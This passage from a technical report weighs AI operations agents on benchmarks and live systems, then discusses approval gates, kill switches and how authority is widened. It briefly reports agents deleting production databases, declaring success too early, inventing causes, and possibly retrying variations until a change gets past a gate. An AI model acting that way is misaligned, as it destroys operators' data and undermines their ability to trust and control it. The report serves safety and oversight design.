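Of the 90 problems, 34 come from AIOpsLab and ITBench, the two older benchmarks on which STRATUS was first tested. Most of these 34 involve a single fault in an application. AIOpsLab splits each failure into four tasks (detecting, locating, explaining and repairing it) and scores them separately, which hides how an early mistake affects later steps. In both benchmarks, the program that creates the fault runs in a visible Pod, so an agent can find it and switch it off.

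Another 13 problems are unlike anything in the older benchmarks. They include damaged disks, operating system faults and failures with several causes. These are the results without noise:

| Agent and model | Both correct, older problems | Both correct, new kinds | Repaired, older problems | Repaired, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% | 71.6% | 74.4% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% | 83.3% | 59.0% |
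| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 41.0% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 10.3% | 46.1% | 12.8% |

Claude Code's combined score fell by more than half, entirely because its success rate at diagnosis fell from 74.5% to 38.5%. It repaired slightly more of the new failures than of the old ones. The other agents got worse at both diagnosis and repair.

The size of the drop is uncertain because 13 problems is a small sample. When distracting noise was added, Claude Code's combined score on the new failures rose from 28.2% to 48.7%, or from 11 to 19 of 39 runs. Distractions are unlikely to help an agent, so much of that rise is probably chance.

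One of the new problems is a disk that intermittently fails to read data, which crashes the databases stored on it. In nine runs, three each for STRATUS, Claude Code and Codex, no agent identified the hardware as the cause. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application, and the researchers saw no sign of the disk checks engineers normally run. On a live system, an agent that made one of these diagnoses might well start editing healthy software while the disk got worse.

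### Why a retry storm is hard to diagnose

A rough calculation shows why the metastable failure in the previous section outlasts its trigger. Suppose the service can process 10,000 attempts a second, well above its normal 3,000. If a burst of processor load makes every attempt fail and each caller retries 30 times, the service receives

3,000 × (1 + 30) = 93,000 attempts a second

That is more than nine times what it can process, so its answers stay late even after the burst ends.

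Clark and colleagues build each metastable problem by combining a bad application setting, such as a bad retry rule, with a limit on a resource, such as processor time, that leaves the system with little spare capacity. The agents usually found the bad setting because it shows up in request traces, but they almost never found the resource limit, which produces no errors. In one run, Codex found the limit but dismissed the bad setting as a side effect. No agent worked out how the two faults interact.

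Agents sometimes repaired these failures anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs. In other runs, their diagnoses were badly wrong. In one problem, a setting makes programs pause constantly to free memory. One agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed, but the agent proposed fixes for it and never restarted the programs.

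### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

Agents repaired between 68% and 89% of the failures they had diagnosed correctly, and between 22% and 62% of those they had misdiagnosed. A correct diagnosis helps, but agents can repair some failures without one.

Clark and colleagues observed two ways this happens. Sometimes the agent recognises a symptom and applies a remedy that usually works, without knowing the cause. In other cases it sees that the failure persists, revises its diagnosis and finds the right repair. The benchmark grades only the diagnosis submitted before the repair, so some agents whose diagnosis was marked wrong did understand the failure in the end. A partly correct diagnosis can also fail the nine questions.

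These figures show how much a successful repair reveals about the agent's explanation. Without noise, Claude Code repaired 75.6% of failures, and in 60.7% of runs both its diagnosis and its repair were correct. So the chance that its diagnosis was right, given that the repair worked, is

60.7 ÷ 75.6 = 80%

The chance that the agent's diagnosis was correct is 72.6% before anyone sees the result of the repair, and a successful repair raises it by less than eight points. For STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, a successful repair raises it from 61.5% to 70%. Across all the tests, between 16% and 36% of successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis.

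If a team's checks are good enough, it can accept that a repair worked and still doubt the agent's account of the cause. The distinction matters most after the outage, when engineers decide what to change permanently. If they rely on a wrong diagnosis, they may spend a week on a component that wasn't at fault.

A wrong diagnosis can also leave unnecessary changes behind. In one SREGym problem, the web front end of an online shop is missing a setting it needs to send requests. STRATUS never looked at the front end and mistook a low memory limit on another component for the cause. Raising that limit doesn't fix the problem. STRATUS can undo a failed attempt, but an agent without undo may leave the edit in place and move on to its next theory.

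### Newer models, mostly tested by vendors

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are no longer the strongest models. The most striking newer result comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu et al., 2026) reports that the company's new agent diagnosed and repaired 100% of the failures in its SREGym evaluation.

This is a vendor's test of its own product, and the accompanying chart refers to SREGym-Lite, not the full set of 90 problems. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes the SREGym team's test of a different system on 21 SREGym-Lite faults. Instead of a language-model agent, this system uses ordinary code to collect evidence from the cluster and a tool called Jev to pick the most likely cause from a list. It passed 80 of 105 diagnoses (76.2%), typically in under 15 seconds. That is a higher rate than any agent achieved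 on the full benchmark, so the smaller set may be easier.

If Devin Oncall faced the same 21 faults, a perfect score would be limited evidence of its reliability, because an agent that fails 13% of the time still has about a 5% chance of solving all 21 (0.87²¹). SREGym is also open source, so any developer can practise on its faults before publishing a score.

In October 2026, Datadog, which sells monitoring software, released Scout 1.0, a model that investigates alerts but does not repair failures. Datadog claims that Scout matches Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on the company's own test cases at a third to an eighth of the cost (Sugue, 2026, *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks*). It also calls a higher setting of Scout "competitive" with leading models on SREGym. Sugue reports costs but no success rates.

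The other recent tests concern finding the causes of incidents. Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model* covers another vendor's announcement. Traversal built *ORCA-Bench* with researchers at Cornell Tech and Columbia, using 1,079 incidents checked by experts. ITBench-AA is a newer version of ITBench, with results on Hugging Face.

| Test | Who tested what | Success means | Result |
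|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym-Lite | Cognition, its own agent | Diagnosis and repair | 100% |
| SREGym-Lite, 21 faults | The benchmark's developers, their Jev system | Diagnosis | 76.2% |
| ITBench-AA | Several companies' models | Apparently diagnosis | 47% for the best, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 49 difficult live cases | ResolveAI, its own model | Finding the cause | 38.8% for a single investigation |
| ORCA-Bench | Traversal and two universities, several models | Finding the cause | 25% for the best |

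The results range from 25% to 100% mainly because the tests differ, so they can't be used to rank the products. They do suggest that agents still often fail to diagnose harder cases. In ORCA-Bench, models gave an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. In ITBench-AA, investigating for longer didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 46% with an average of 31 steps per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30% with an average of 83. Models that kept investigating tended to report extra causes, including the benchmark's own fault injector.

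ResolveAI says five SRE-1 investigations together match the best general model it tested, at lower cost. Investigations can safely run at the same time because they only read data. Simultaneous repairs could interfere with each other, so the method doesn't work for agents that change the system.

Incident-Arena, discussed in the previous section, provides the best independent evidence of how well recent models perform repairs. A little over a third of the attempts in it succeeded, though its checks are stricter than SREGym's.

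### Reports from live systems

Benchmarks test agents on systems much smaller than those large companies run. SREGym's biggest application has 40 services, while a company such as Netflix or Uber runs thousands. Reports from live systems don't have this weakness, but they contain far less detail.

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair network failures at Microsoft Azure, where the author works. One agent decides whether an incident is suitable for automatic repair, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. The system limits how many devices each action can affect and saves their settings so that it can restore them. Malik reports these results after several months:

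- The agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood failures without human help.
- Repairs took minutes instead of hours.
- Fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers.
- There were "zero critical incidents", and every rollback finished in time.

Malik's report of zero critical incidents, if accurate, would be the best evidence that agents can safely change a very large system. But the zero is hard to interpret because Malik doesn't say how many incidents or actions it covers. If an event never occurs in n independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After 300 actions without a critical incident, the rate could still be about 1%. If engineers cause one critical incident per 10,000 actions, agents would need about 30,000 actions without one to show that they are no worse.

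Malik compares the agents with a "human-driven baseline" but doesn't explain whether the engineers in it handled the same kinds of failure. The selection of incidents also favours the agents, because they work alone only on approved categories and lose a category if they fail at it too often. Suppose they resolve 95% of 600 simple incidents and 60% of 400 difficult ones, for an overall rate of 81%. If the system returns the difficult ones to engineers, the agents' rate rises to 95% even though they haven't improved. Restricting the agents this way is sensible, but it means the 90% doesn't apply to incidents in general.

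Malik reports zero critical incidents, but the count has had no outside check. Malik attributes it to the fact that no potentially harmful action reached production without proper verification, but an action that passed verification could still have caused harm. The rollbacks show that some actions needed to be reversed, though Malik gives their share only as "a small percentage".

Reports from Devin Oncall's customers have similar gaps. Rachleff and colleagues report that the agent handles thousands of live alerts a day, and that at AngelList, an investment platform, it dealt with half of all incidents from start to finish. They don't report how many of its actions were wrong. They acknowledge that earlier agents declared success too soon and attempted large code changes where a simple rollback would have worked.

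Companies seem willing to let AI agents change live systems without data on how reliably they do it. TechTarget's *DASH 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which 86% of respondents were comfortable with AI making low-risk configuration changes on its own. The article also says that nobody outside Datadog had data on the quality of its agents' fixes, or on how often the agents finish without human help. Evidence from live systems is also scarce in wider reliability research. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviewed 1,003 studies on the reliability of cloud, edge and AI systems and found that only 15.8% used production data or a live deployment. That figure is approximate because a language model did much of the sorting from abstracts.

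### A failed repair can cost nothing or a great deal

In all these success rates, an agent that deletes the database counts the same as one that changes nothing useful, because both failed to repair the system.

Suppose an engineer would take 40 minutes to end an outage at the online shop, and the shop uses an agent that repairs 75% of outages in 10 minutes and leaves the rest to the engineer.

| Case | Length of outage when the agent fails | Average length of outage |
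|---|---|---|
| No agent | – | 40 minutes |
| Failed repairs do no damage | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Failed repairs make things much worse | 200 minutes | 57.5 minutes |

An agent with a 75% success rate can halve the shop's downtime or increase it by nearly half, depending on how long outages last when its repair fails. The agent is worth using only if those outages average less than 130 minutes. SREGym's published scores don't show whether an agent meets that threshold.

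The benchmark could provide this information fairly easily, because it already sends user requests throughout each run. For each problem, researchers would also need a run in which no agent acts:

extra harm = failed requests with the agent − failed requests without it

A negative number means that the agent helped. Lost data would need a separate count.

Repair scores are also weak evidence about how safely agents make routine changes to a healthy system. A risky repair can be worth attempting during an outage because users are already suffering, but a harmful routine change damages a system that was working. Most of the deletions described earlier happened during ordinary work such as moving a website or rebuilding a test copy. Routine changes are probably easier than repairs, so SREGym's failure rates could greatly overstate the risk per routine change. Measuring the difference would require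 testing agents on routine changes.

SREGym plants a fault in every problem, so it never tests whether an agent can recognise a false alarm and do nothing. Malik's figure of under 5% for unnecessary repairs is the closest evidence, but it measures only the agents' share of needless actions, not how often they act when an alert is false.

### Do gates reduce harm?

No published study appears to have compared how much harm agents cause on a live service with and without gates. The STRATUS experiment compared undo with no undo, but it counted solved problems rather than harm. The tests of AgentSpec and Cordon counted blocked actions on tasks that the researchers had chosen because they were dangerous. Malik rates layered safeguards above a single layer of authorisation in a chart, but doesn't describe an experiment behind the ratings.

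Bilal and colleagues explain why evidence from neighbouring fields doesn't establish how reliable agents are at operating live systems. Network engineers have good tools for checking a change before it runs, and these tools make suitable gates. But the tools' track record doesn't establish that a language-model agent can work successfully when its changes must pass those checks. An agent whose change is refused might find a safer repair, or it might try variations until one gets through.

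A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks, including outages, false alarms and routine changes, with the gates switched on in half of the runs. It would have to count both the harm the gates prevent and the good repairs they block, because otherwise a gate that blocks every change would get a perfect score.

Detecting a drop in harmful agent runs from 4% without gates to 1% with them would take about 420 runs in each group, according to the sample-size formula for canaries. SREGym already reports 270 runs for each combination of agent, model and noise, so a test of that size is feasible. Rare disasters are much harder to study. Detecting a drop in the chance of a destroyed database from one in 2,000 changes to one in 10,000 would take about 29,400 changes in each group. A benchmark that allows up to 30 minutes per run would need as much as 3.4 years of cluster time for both groups,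 though it could use many clusters at once.

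## Which changes should need a person's approval?

An approval step is a gate where a person does the check. Some of the systems described earlier have one. A rollout tool sends unclear canary results to a person for a decision, and He and Yu's system requires a person's approval before any firewall change. A person can object to a change for reasons that nobody has written into a rule. But people take minutes to answer, which costs money during an outage.

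### Three positions

Some organisations want a person to review every production change, because nobody can list all the dangerous ones in advance. Amazon moved in this direction after the Cost Explorer interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* quotes AWS as saying it now has "mandatory peer review for production access". According to the Financial Times report the article summarises, AWS had given its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. Those engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes would normally require it. AWS's wording doesn't make clear whether a colleague now reviews each change or only the decision to grant access.

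Amazon's retail business adopted a more explicit rule in March 2026, after the outages on its shopping site. Business Insider reported that for 90 days, two people had to review each change to the company's most important retail systems.

Chen and colleagues, who built STRATUS to work without people, argue that human review can't keep up with the number of failures in a large cloud. Their design relies on being able to undo changes instead of having a person approve them.

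Matt Garman, the head of AWS, has a similar objection to checking every step of a long task. *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes his calculation that an agent with a 0.1% error rate succeeds only about 35% of the time over 1,000 loops. The exact figure is 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), assuming that a single error ruins the task and the agent never corrects itself. A reviewer who caught half of the errors would raise the success rate to 61%, but at one minute per step the review would take almost 17 hours.

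Others take positions between these two. He and Yu's system bases an agent's authority on the action's blast radius and reversibility, while Malik's bases it on the agent's record. Jarmak would widen authority gradually for each class of action, but some actions would always need approval, however good the agent's record.

### When is approval worth the wait?

Suppose an outage costs the shop $1,000 a minute and an approval takes ten minutes, so waiting costs $10,000. The agent is considering two repairs. It could restart the web service, which is the wrong choice 10% of the time and then adds five minutes to the outage. Or it could delete a database volume that seems to be damaged, which is wrong only 0.1% of the time but then loses $50 million in orders and customers. The expected cost of an error, meaning the average over many such decisions, is

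restart: 0.1 × 5 × $1,000 = $500
deletion: 0.001 × $50,000,000 = $50,000

The agent should make the restart without asking, even though the restart is a hundred times more likely to be wrong than the deletion. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $500 on the restart, and waiting for the review would cost $10,000. The deletion should need approval because a perfect reviewer would save $50,000 for the same $10,000 cost.

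Real reviewers miss things, so the full comparison is

gain from approval = share of errors caught × expected cost of an error − cost of waiting

The table adds two variations on the deletion. In one, the agent is wrong less often. In the other, the provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours, so a wrong deletion extends the outage by half an hour instead of destroying the company's records.

| Action | Expected cost of an error | Gain if the reviewer catches every error | Gain if the reviewer catches half |
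|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | $500 | −$9,500 | −$9,750 |
| Deletion, wrong 0.1% of the time | $50,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| Deletion, wrong 0.03% of the time | $15,000 | $5,000 | −$2,500 |
| Deletion with 48-hour recovery, wrong 0.1% of the time | $30 | −$9,970 | −$9,985 |

In the original case, a reviewer who catches half of the errors is worth waiting for, and would be even if he caught only 20%. When the agent is wrong only 0.03% of the time, the reviewer who catches half costs more than he saves. The delay before permanent deletion matters far more than the reviewer's skill. It reduces the expected cost from $50,000 to $30, so requiring approval during the outage no longer makes sense. This supports Chen and colleagues' view, but only for actions that the system can actually reverse.

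The answer also depends on whether there is an outage. If the shop is working normally, a ten-minute wait costs only the reviewer's time, perhaps $20. A change with an expected cost of $500 is well worth reviewing, even if the reviewer catches only half of the errors. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both lost their data during ordinary work, when a ten-minute wait would have cost almost nothing. So the strongest argument against approval, that outages can't wait, doesn't apply to most of the deletions on record.

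Companies should be more cautious than these averages suggest, for two reasons. First, losing $50 million might put a company out of business, leaving it no later decisions over which to average the loss. Second, the error rate for rare disasters is nearly impossible to measure. A perfect reviewer is worth the wait if the deletion is wrong at least 0.02% of the time, and the agent would need about 15,000 deletions without a disaster to show that its error rate is lower. Few companies will ever have such a record, which is a good reason for Jarmak's permanent floor.

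### How much freedom do companies give agents?

The best survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), covers agents of all kinds, not only those that operate infrastructure. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results concern the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot use, in fields from banking to healthcare.

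In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. The interviewed teams said they often released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes inside the company did less harm and colleagues were there to notice them. Even agents that served customers usually assisted an expert, who made the final check.

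Garman's arithmetic helps explain the limit of ten steps. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, ten steps succeed 99% of the time. But counting steps is a poor way to limit an operations agent, because most steps only read data and a single one can delete a volume, as PocketOS's agent did with one request.

These teams could also tolerate delays. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and the interviewed teams reported that their agents were still about ten times faster than people. An agent repairing an outage has less time. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks, and they advise against treating the percentages as fixed rates for the whole industry. The figures also predate most of the models discussed in the previous section.

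### What AWS's operations agent may do by itself

AWS has widened the authority of its DevOps Agent. In December 2025, it advised customers to give the agent read-only permissions. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, the agent starts work without being asked when an alert arrives. It examines metrics, logs, recent code changes and deployments, looks for the root cause and proposes a repair.

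Since 25 August 2026, it has also been able to make changes. AWS's *What's new* calls these "directed actions", meaning operations that a customer explicitly asks for. They are off until the customer supplies a role for the agent and switches the feature on. An operator must approve every change, and the customer's audit log records who approved it.

In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature on two deliberately broken demonstration systems. In the first, a missing firewall rule cut off a database. The agent found the cause and planned to restore the rule, but the system blocked the repair because it wasn't on AWS's list of supported operations. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, and after Takayama gave it, the agent added the route and restored the application.

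In this design, an approval limits what the agent can do. AWS's standard role allows almost everything except managing identities and accounts, far more than any single repair needs. But when an operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation on the specified resources. The agent can't get approval for a new route and then use the credentials to resize a database. Jarmak distinguishes this kind of gate from an advisory review, where the agent can carry on even after a rejection.

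Some requests fail even with approval. The agent refuses to delete servers, databases or storage, and tells the operator to do it with their own credentials. It also refuses to change the boundaries on its own permissions, or to start a program with a role that might indirectly give the agent more power. So in the earlier example, AWS doesn't trust the agent with the $50,000 risk even when a reviewer approves the change. The shop's storage setting is a harder case, because changing it doesn't delete anything immediately.

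Takayama's test also differed from the rule that AWS set for its own staff, because Takayama both requested the repair and approved it. Peer review needs someone who didn't make the request. Self-approval confirms that the agent is doing what its operator wants, but an operator who has misunderstood the outage will approve the wrong repair.

AWS also describes a slower route, in which its coding agent Kiro edits the configuration file and submits the edit for review. When a developer accepts the edit, the normal deployment process applies it. This leaves a reviewed record of the change, which direct commands do not, and a canary can run before the change reaches everyone.

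Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent lets customers choose whether a person must approve its actions. In review mode, it proposes an action and waits for approval. In autonomous mode, it acts without approval, within the permissions the customer has given it. The two products therefore differ in whether customers can remove human approval altogether.

### Approving rules instead of actions

With AWS Greenlight, which AWS announced in December 2026 and still offers only as a preview, people make their decision earlier, when they approve the rules an agent must follow. The service checks each of the agent's tool calls against these rules and blocks any call that breaks them. By default, it denies access to every tool and network address. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts the rules from material such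 as a company's procedures and security standards, and the people reviewing them can see which recorded calls a rule would have blocked before they accept it.

One careful decision about a rule can cover thousands of actions, and nobody has to make it in the middle of an outage. Greenlight uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic, to find rules that conflict or that leave a way around the agent's limits. But this can't establish that the rules are right. For example, it can prove that an agent will never run more than five database copies, but not that the reporting system can handle five. A mistake in a rule also repeats every time the rule applies, while a mistaken approval affects only one change.

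AWS's other December announcements cover agent identity and testing. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that a new service will give every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity, so audit logs no longer have to record an agent's work under an engineer's name. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) describes AWS Ops Agent as the next version of DevOps Agent, now generally available. It also reports a preview of database branching, which gives an agent an isolated version of a production database for testing changes. The shop's agent could try a new database structure on a branch first and show the reviewer the result.

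### Why people approve most requests

The less attention people pay to approval requests, the less protection approval provides. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts concern commands on a developer's own computer, but an engineer who oversees an operations agent is in a similar position.

A high approval rate can come from careful reviewers as well as careless ones, since most requests may deserve approval. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful. A reviewer who reads everything and refuses the harmful request plus six doubtful ones approves 93%, and so does a reviewer who refuses seven at random without reading any. The first catches every harmful request, while the second catches 7% of them. In the deletion example, the second reviewer would save $3,500 and cost $10,000 in waiting, so the shop would be better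 off without that reviewer.

To learn which kind of reviewer it has, the shop has to measure how often the reviewer approves harmful requests. Waiting for real ones takes too long. Jarmak makes the same point about automatic graders, noting that a sample of 100 ordinary items may contain only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The shop could plant harmful requests among real requests and use software that refuses to run the planted ones even if the reviewer approves them. If an engineer catches 10 of 20, the engineer's true detection rate is probably between 27% and 73%, which is a wide range but rules out someone who approves everything.

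Reviewers obviously pay less attention when they get too many requests. If the shop's agents propose 50 changes a day and each deserves ten minutes, reviewing them takes an engineer more than eight hours, a full working day. An engineer with other work to do will spend one minute on each. AWS acknowledges the same problem with code, where teams under pressure approve changes without examining them thoroughly. AWS was promoting an agent that reviews changes before release, but its observation doesn't depend on how well that agent works.

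Even careful review can make people too confident in a change. DQ Channels' *Agent-to-Agent integration between New Relic and AWS DevOps agent accelerates incident resolution* cites a New Relic survey in which 94% of leaders rated AI-written code as higher quality during review, while 78% reported more incidents after deployment. New Relic sells tools for finding incidents, and companies that deploy more code will tend to have more of them even if the code's quality is unchanged. Still, the results fit the earlier examples of changes that look fine until real users arrive.

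The shop could add an AI reviewer to reject obvious mistakes before they reach a person. But if the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent, it may well make the same mistakes. The engineer may also relax because something has already checked the change. Sending the engineer fewer requests would help more. If the shop can use rules to decide 45 of the 50 changes, the engineer can review the remaining five with full attention in 50 minutes.

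### What the reviewer needs to see

Grigorev let `terraform destroy` run without seeing a list of what it would delete. A good request puts the facts that could change the decision in front of the reviewer. For the shop's database, it might look like this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Raise the orders database from three copies to five; leave the storage setting as it is |
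| Scope | All customers; one database; no other service shares it |
| Current health | At 14:02, 4% of requests fail; copy 0 takes the writes; the newest backup that restored successfully is six hours old |
| Undo plan | Return to three copies and keep all volumes; took four minutes in last month's test |
| Stopping conditions | Software reverses the change if more than 6% of requests fail for two minutes |
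| Expiry | 14:17, or earlier if another copy takes over the writes |

The same request could have read "Increase database capacity to resolve the outage. Approve?" That would be accurate, but the same words would also describe a change that made the volumes deletable.

Ordinary software should fill in as much of the approval request as it can. The agent can explain the reason for the change, but the difference between the old and new settings should come from a dry run, and the error rate from the monitoring system. Otherwise, an agent that has misread a dashboard will confidently pass its mistake on to the reviewer. AWS says its agent's repair plans include the actions, a way to validate success and a way to revert the change. That covers much of the table, but the reviewer also needs to know whether the plan to revert has ever worked.

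Approval should apply only to the change in the request. If the agent revises the number of copies from five to six, it has to ask again. The approval's expiry time limits how old the health figures can be when the change runs.

Making refusal easy is also worthwhile. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. who can only accept or reject a change will be tempted to accept it, since rejecting it leaves the outage in place. A third choice, such as moving traffic elsewhere while a colleague reviews the proposed deletion, would let the engineer reduce the harm without accepting the risk.

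### Widening authority, and taking it back

A company can start an agent with little authority and add more as its record grows. Jarmak recommends keeping a separate record for each class of action. A hundred good restarts say something about the next restart, but very little about whether the agent can edit a firewall. For restarts of the shop's web Pods, the steps might be:

1. The agent proposes a restart and an engineer performs it.
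2. The agent performs the restart after an engineer approves it.
3. The agent restarts one Pod at a time without asking, up to three an hour, and an engineer reads the log the next day.

The shop could move restarts from the second step to the third after 100 approved restarts with at most ten mistakes, none of which added more than five minutes to an outage. Restarts are frequent and failed ones do little harm, so the shop could gather this evidence within weeks. Deleting a volume would stay at the first step permanently.

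The approved restarts make the agent look somewhat better than it is, because the engineer has already rejected the worst proposals. The shop should therefore also count the proposals the engineer refused. If the engineer refused 20 of 120 proposals because they were bad, the other 100 alone don't show what the agent would do unsupervised.

The record also applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can break an agent built around an older one, and some teams keep running the old model for that reason. AWS's agent changes even without a new model, because it now stores lessons from customers' corrections and uses them in later investigations. After a new model, new tools or a major change to the agent's instructions, the shop should again require a person's approval for the agent's restarts until it has a new record. A smaller change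 might justify a shorter test.

Taking authority away from an agent should require less evidence than granting it. One restart that causes serious harm, or a failure rate above 10% over the last 50 restarts, could move the agent back a step automatically. Moving it back unnecessarily loses the shop some time on restarts, but waiting for statistical certainty exposes customers to any further failures in the meantime.

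In October 2026, AWS added reviews that rate a finished investigation as helpful or not helpful, with a breakdown by criterion. These reviews could help the shop decide whether to trust the agent's diagnoses. They are weaker evidence for letting it make changes, because a helpful investigation can still end in a harmful repair. To judge the changes, the shop would need to record how each one affected customers.

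### Who can stop the agent?

During an incident, any engineer on call should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone, but restarting it should require approval from the person in charge of the incident. Stopping shouldn't need approval because a late stop can result in the loss of a database, while an unnecessary one only interrupts automated repair for a few minutes.

Operators need a way to stop an agent from outside it, by revoking its credentials or blocking its connection to the tools, because a message telling it to stop works only if the model acts on it. AWS lets operators send messages to a running investigation, which is useful for redirecting an agent that is following the wrong lead, but these messages have the same limitation. The airline Delta has built an external switch. According to MarketBeat, it blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation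 scores cross a threshold, and Delta's agents also work under human supervision.

An automatic switch needs a signal that changes early enough, but no evaluation score would have changed before PocketOS's agent sent its request. For an operations agent, the number of deletions in the past minute or an attempt to use an unfamiliar credential would trigger the switch sooner than a score calculated from finished tasks.

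Stopping the agent doesn't stop everything it has started. Once the shop's API server has accepted a new memory limit, the Deployment controller continues the rollout even if the agent loses access. The engineer needs a list of the agent's unfinished changes and permission to pause or reverse each one. Some changes are safer to finish. For example, interrupting a database halfway through a move to new machines may be riskier than letting the move run for another minute. The switch that stops the agent also has to work when the cluster is down, so its credentials and controls should sit on a separate system, and the engineers should practise using it.
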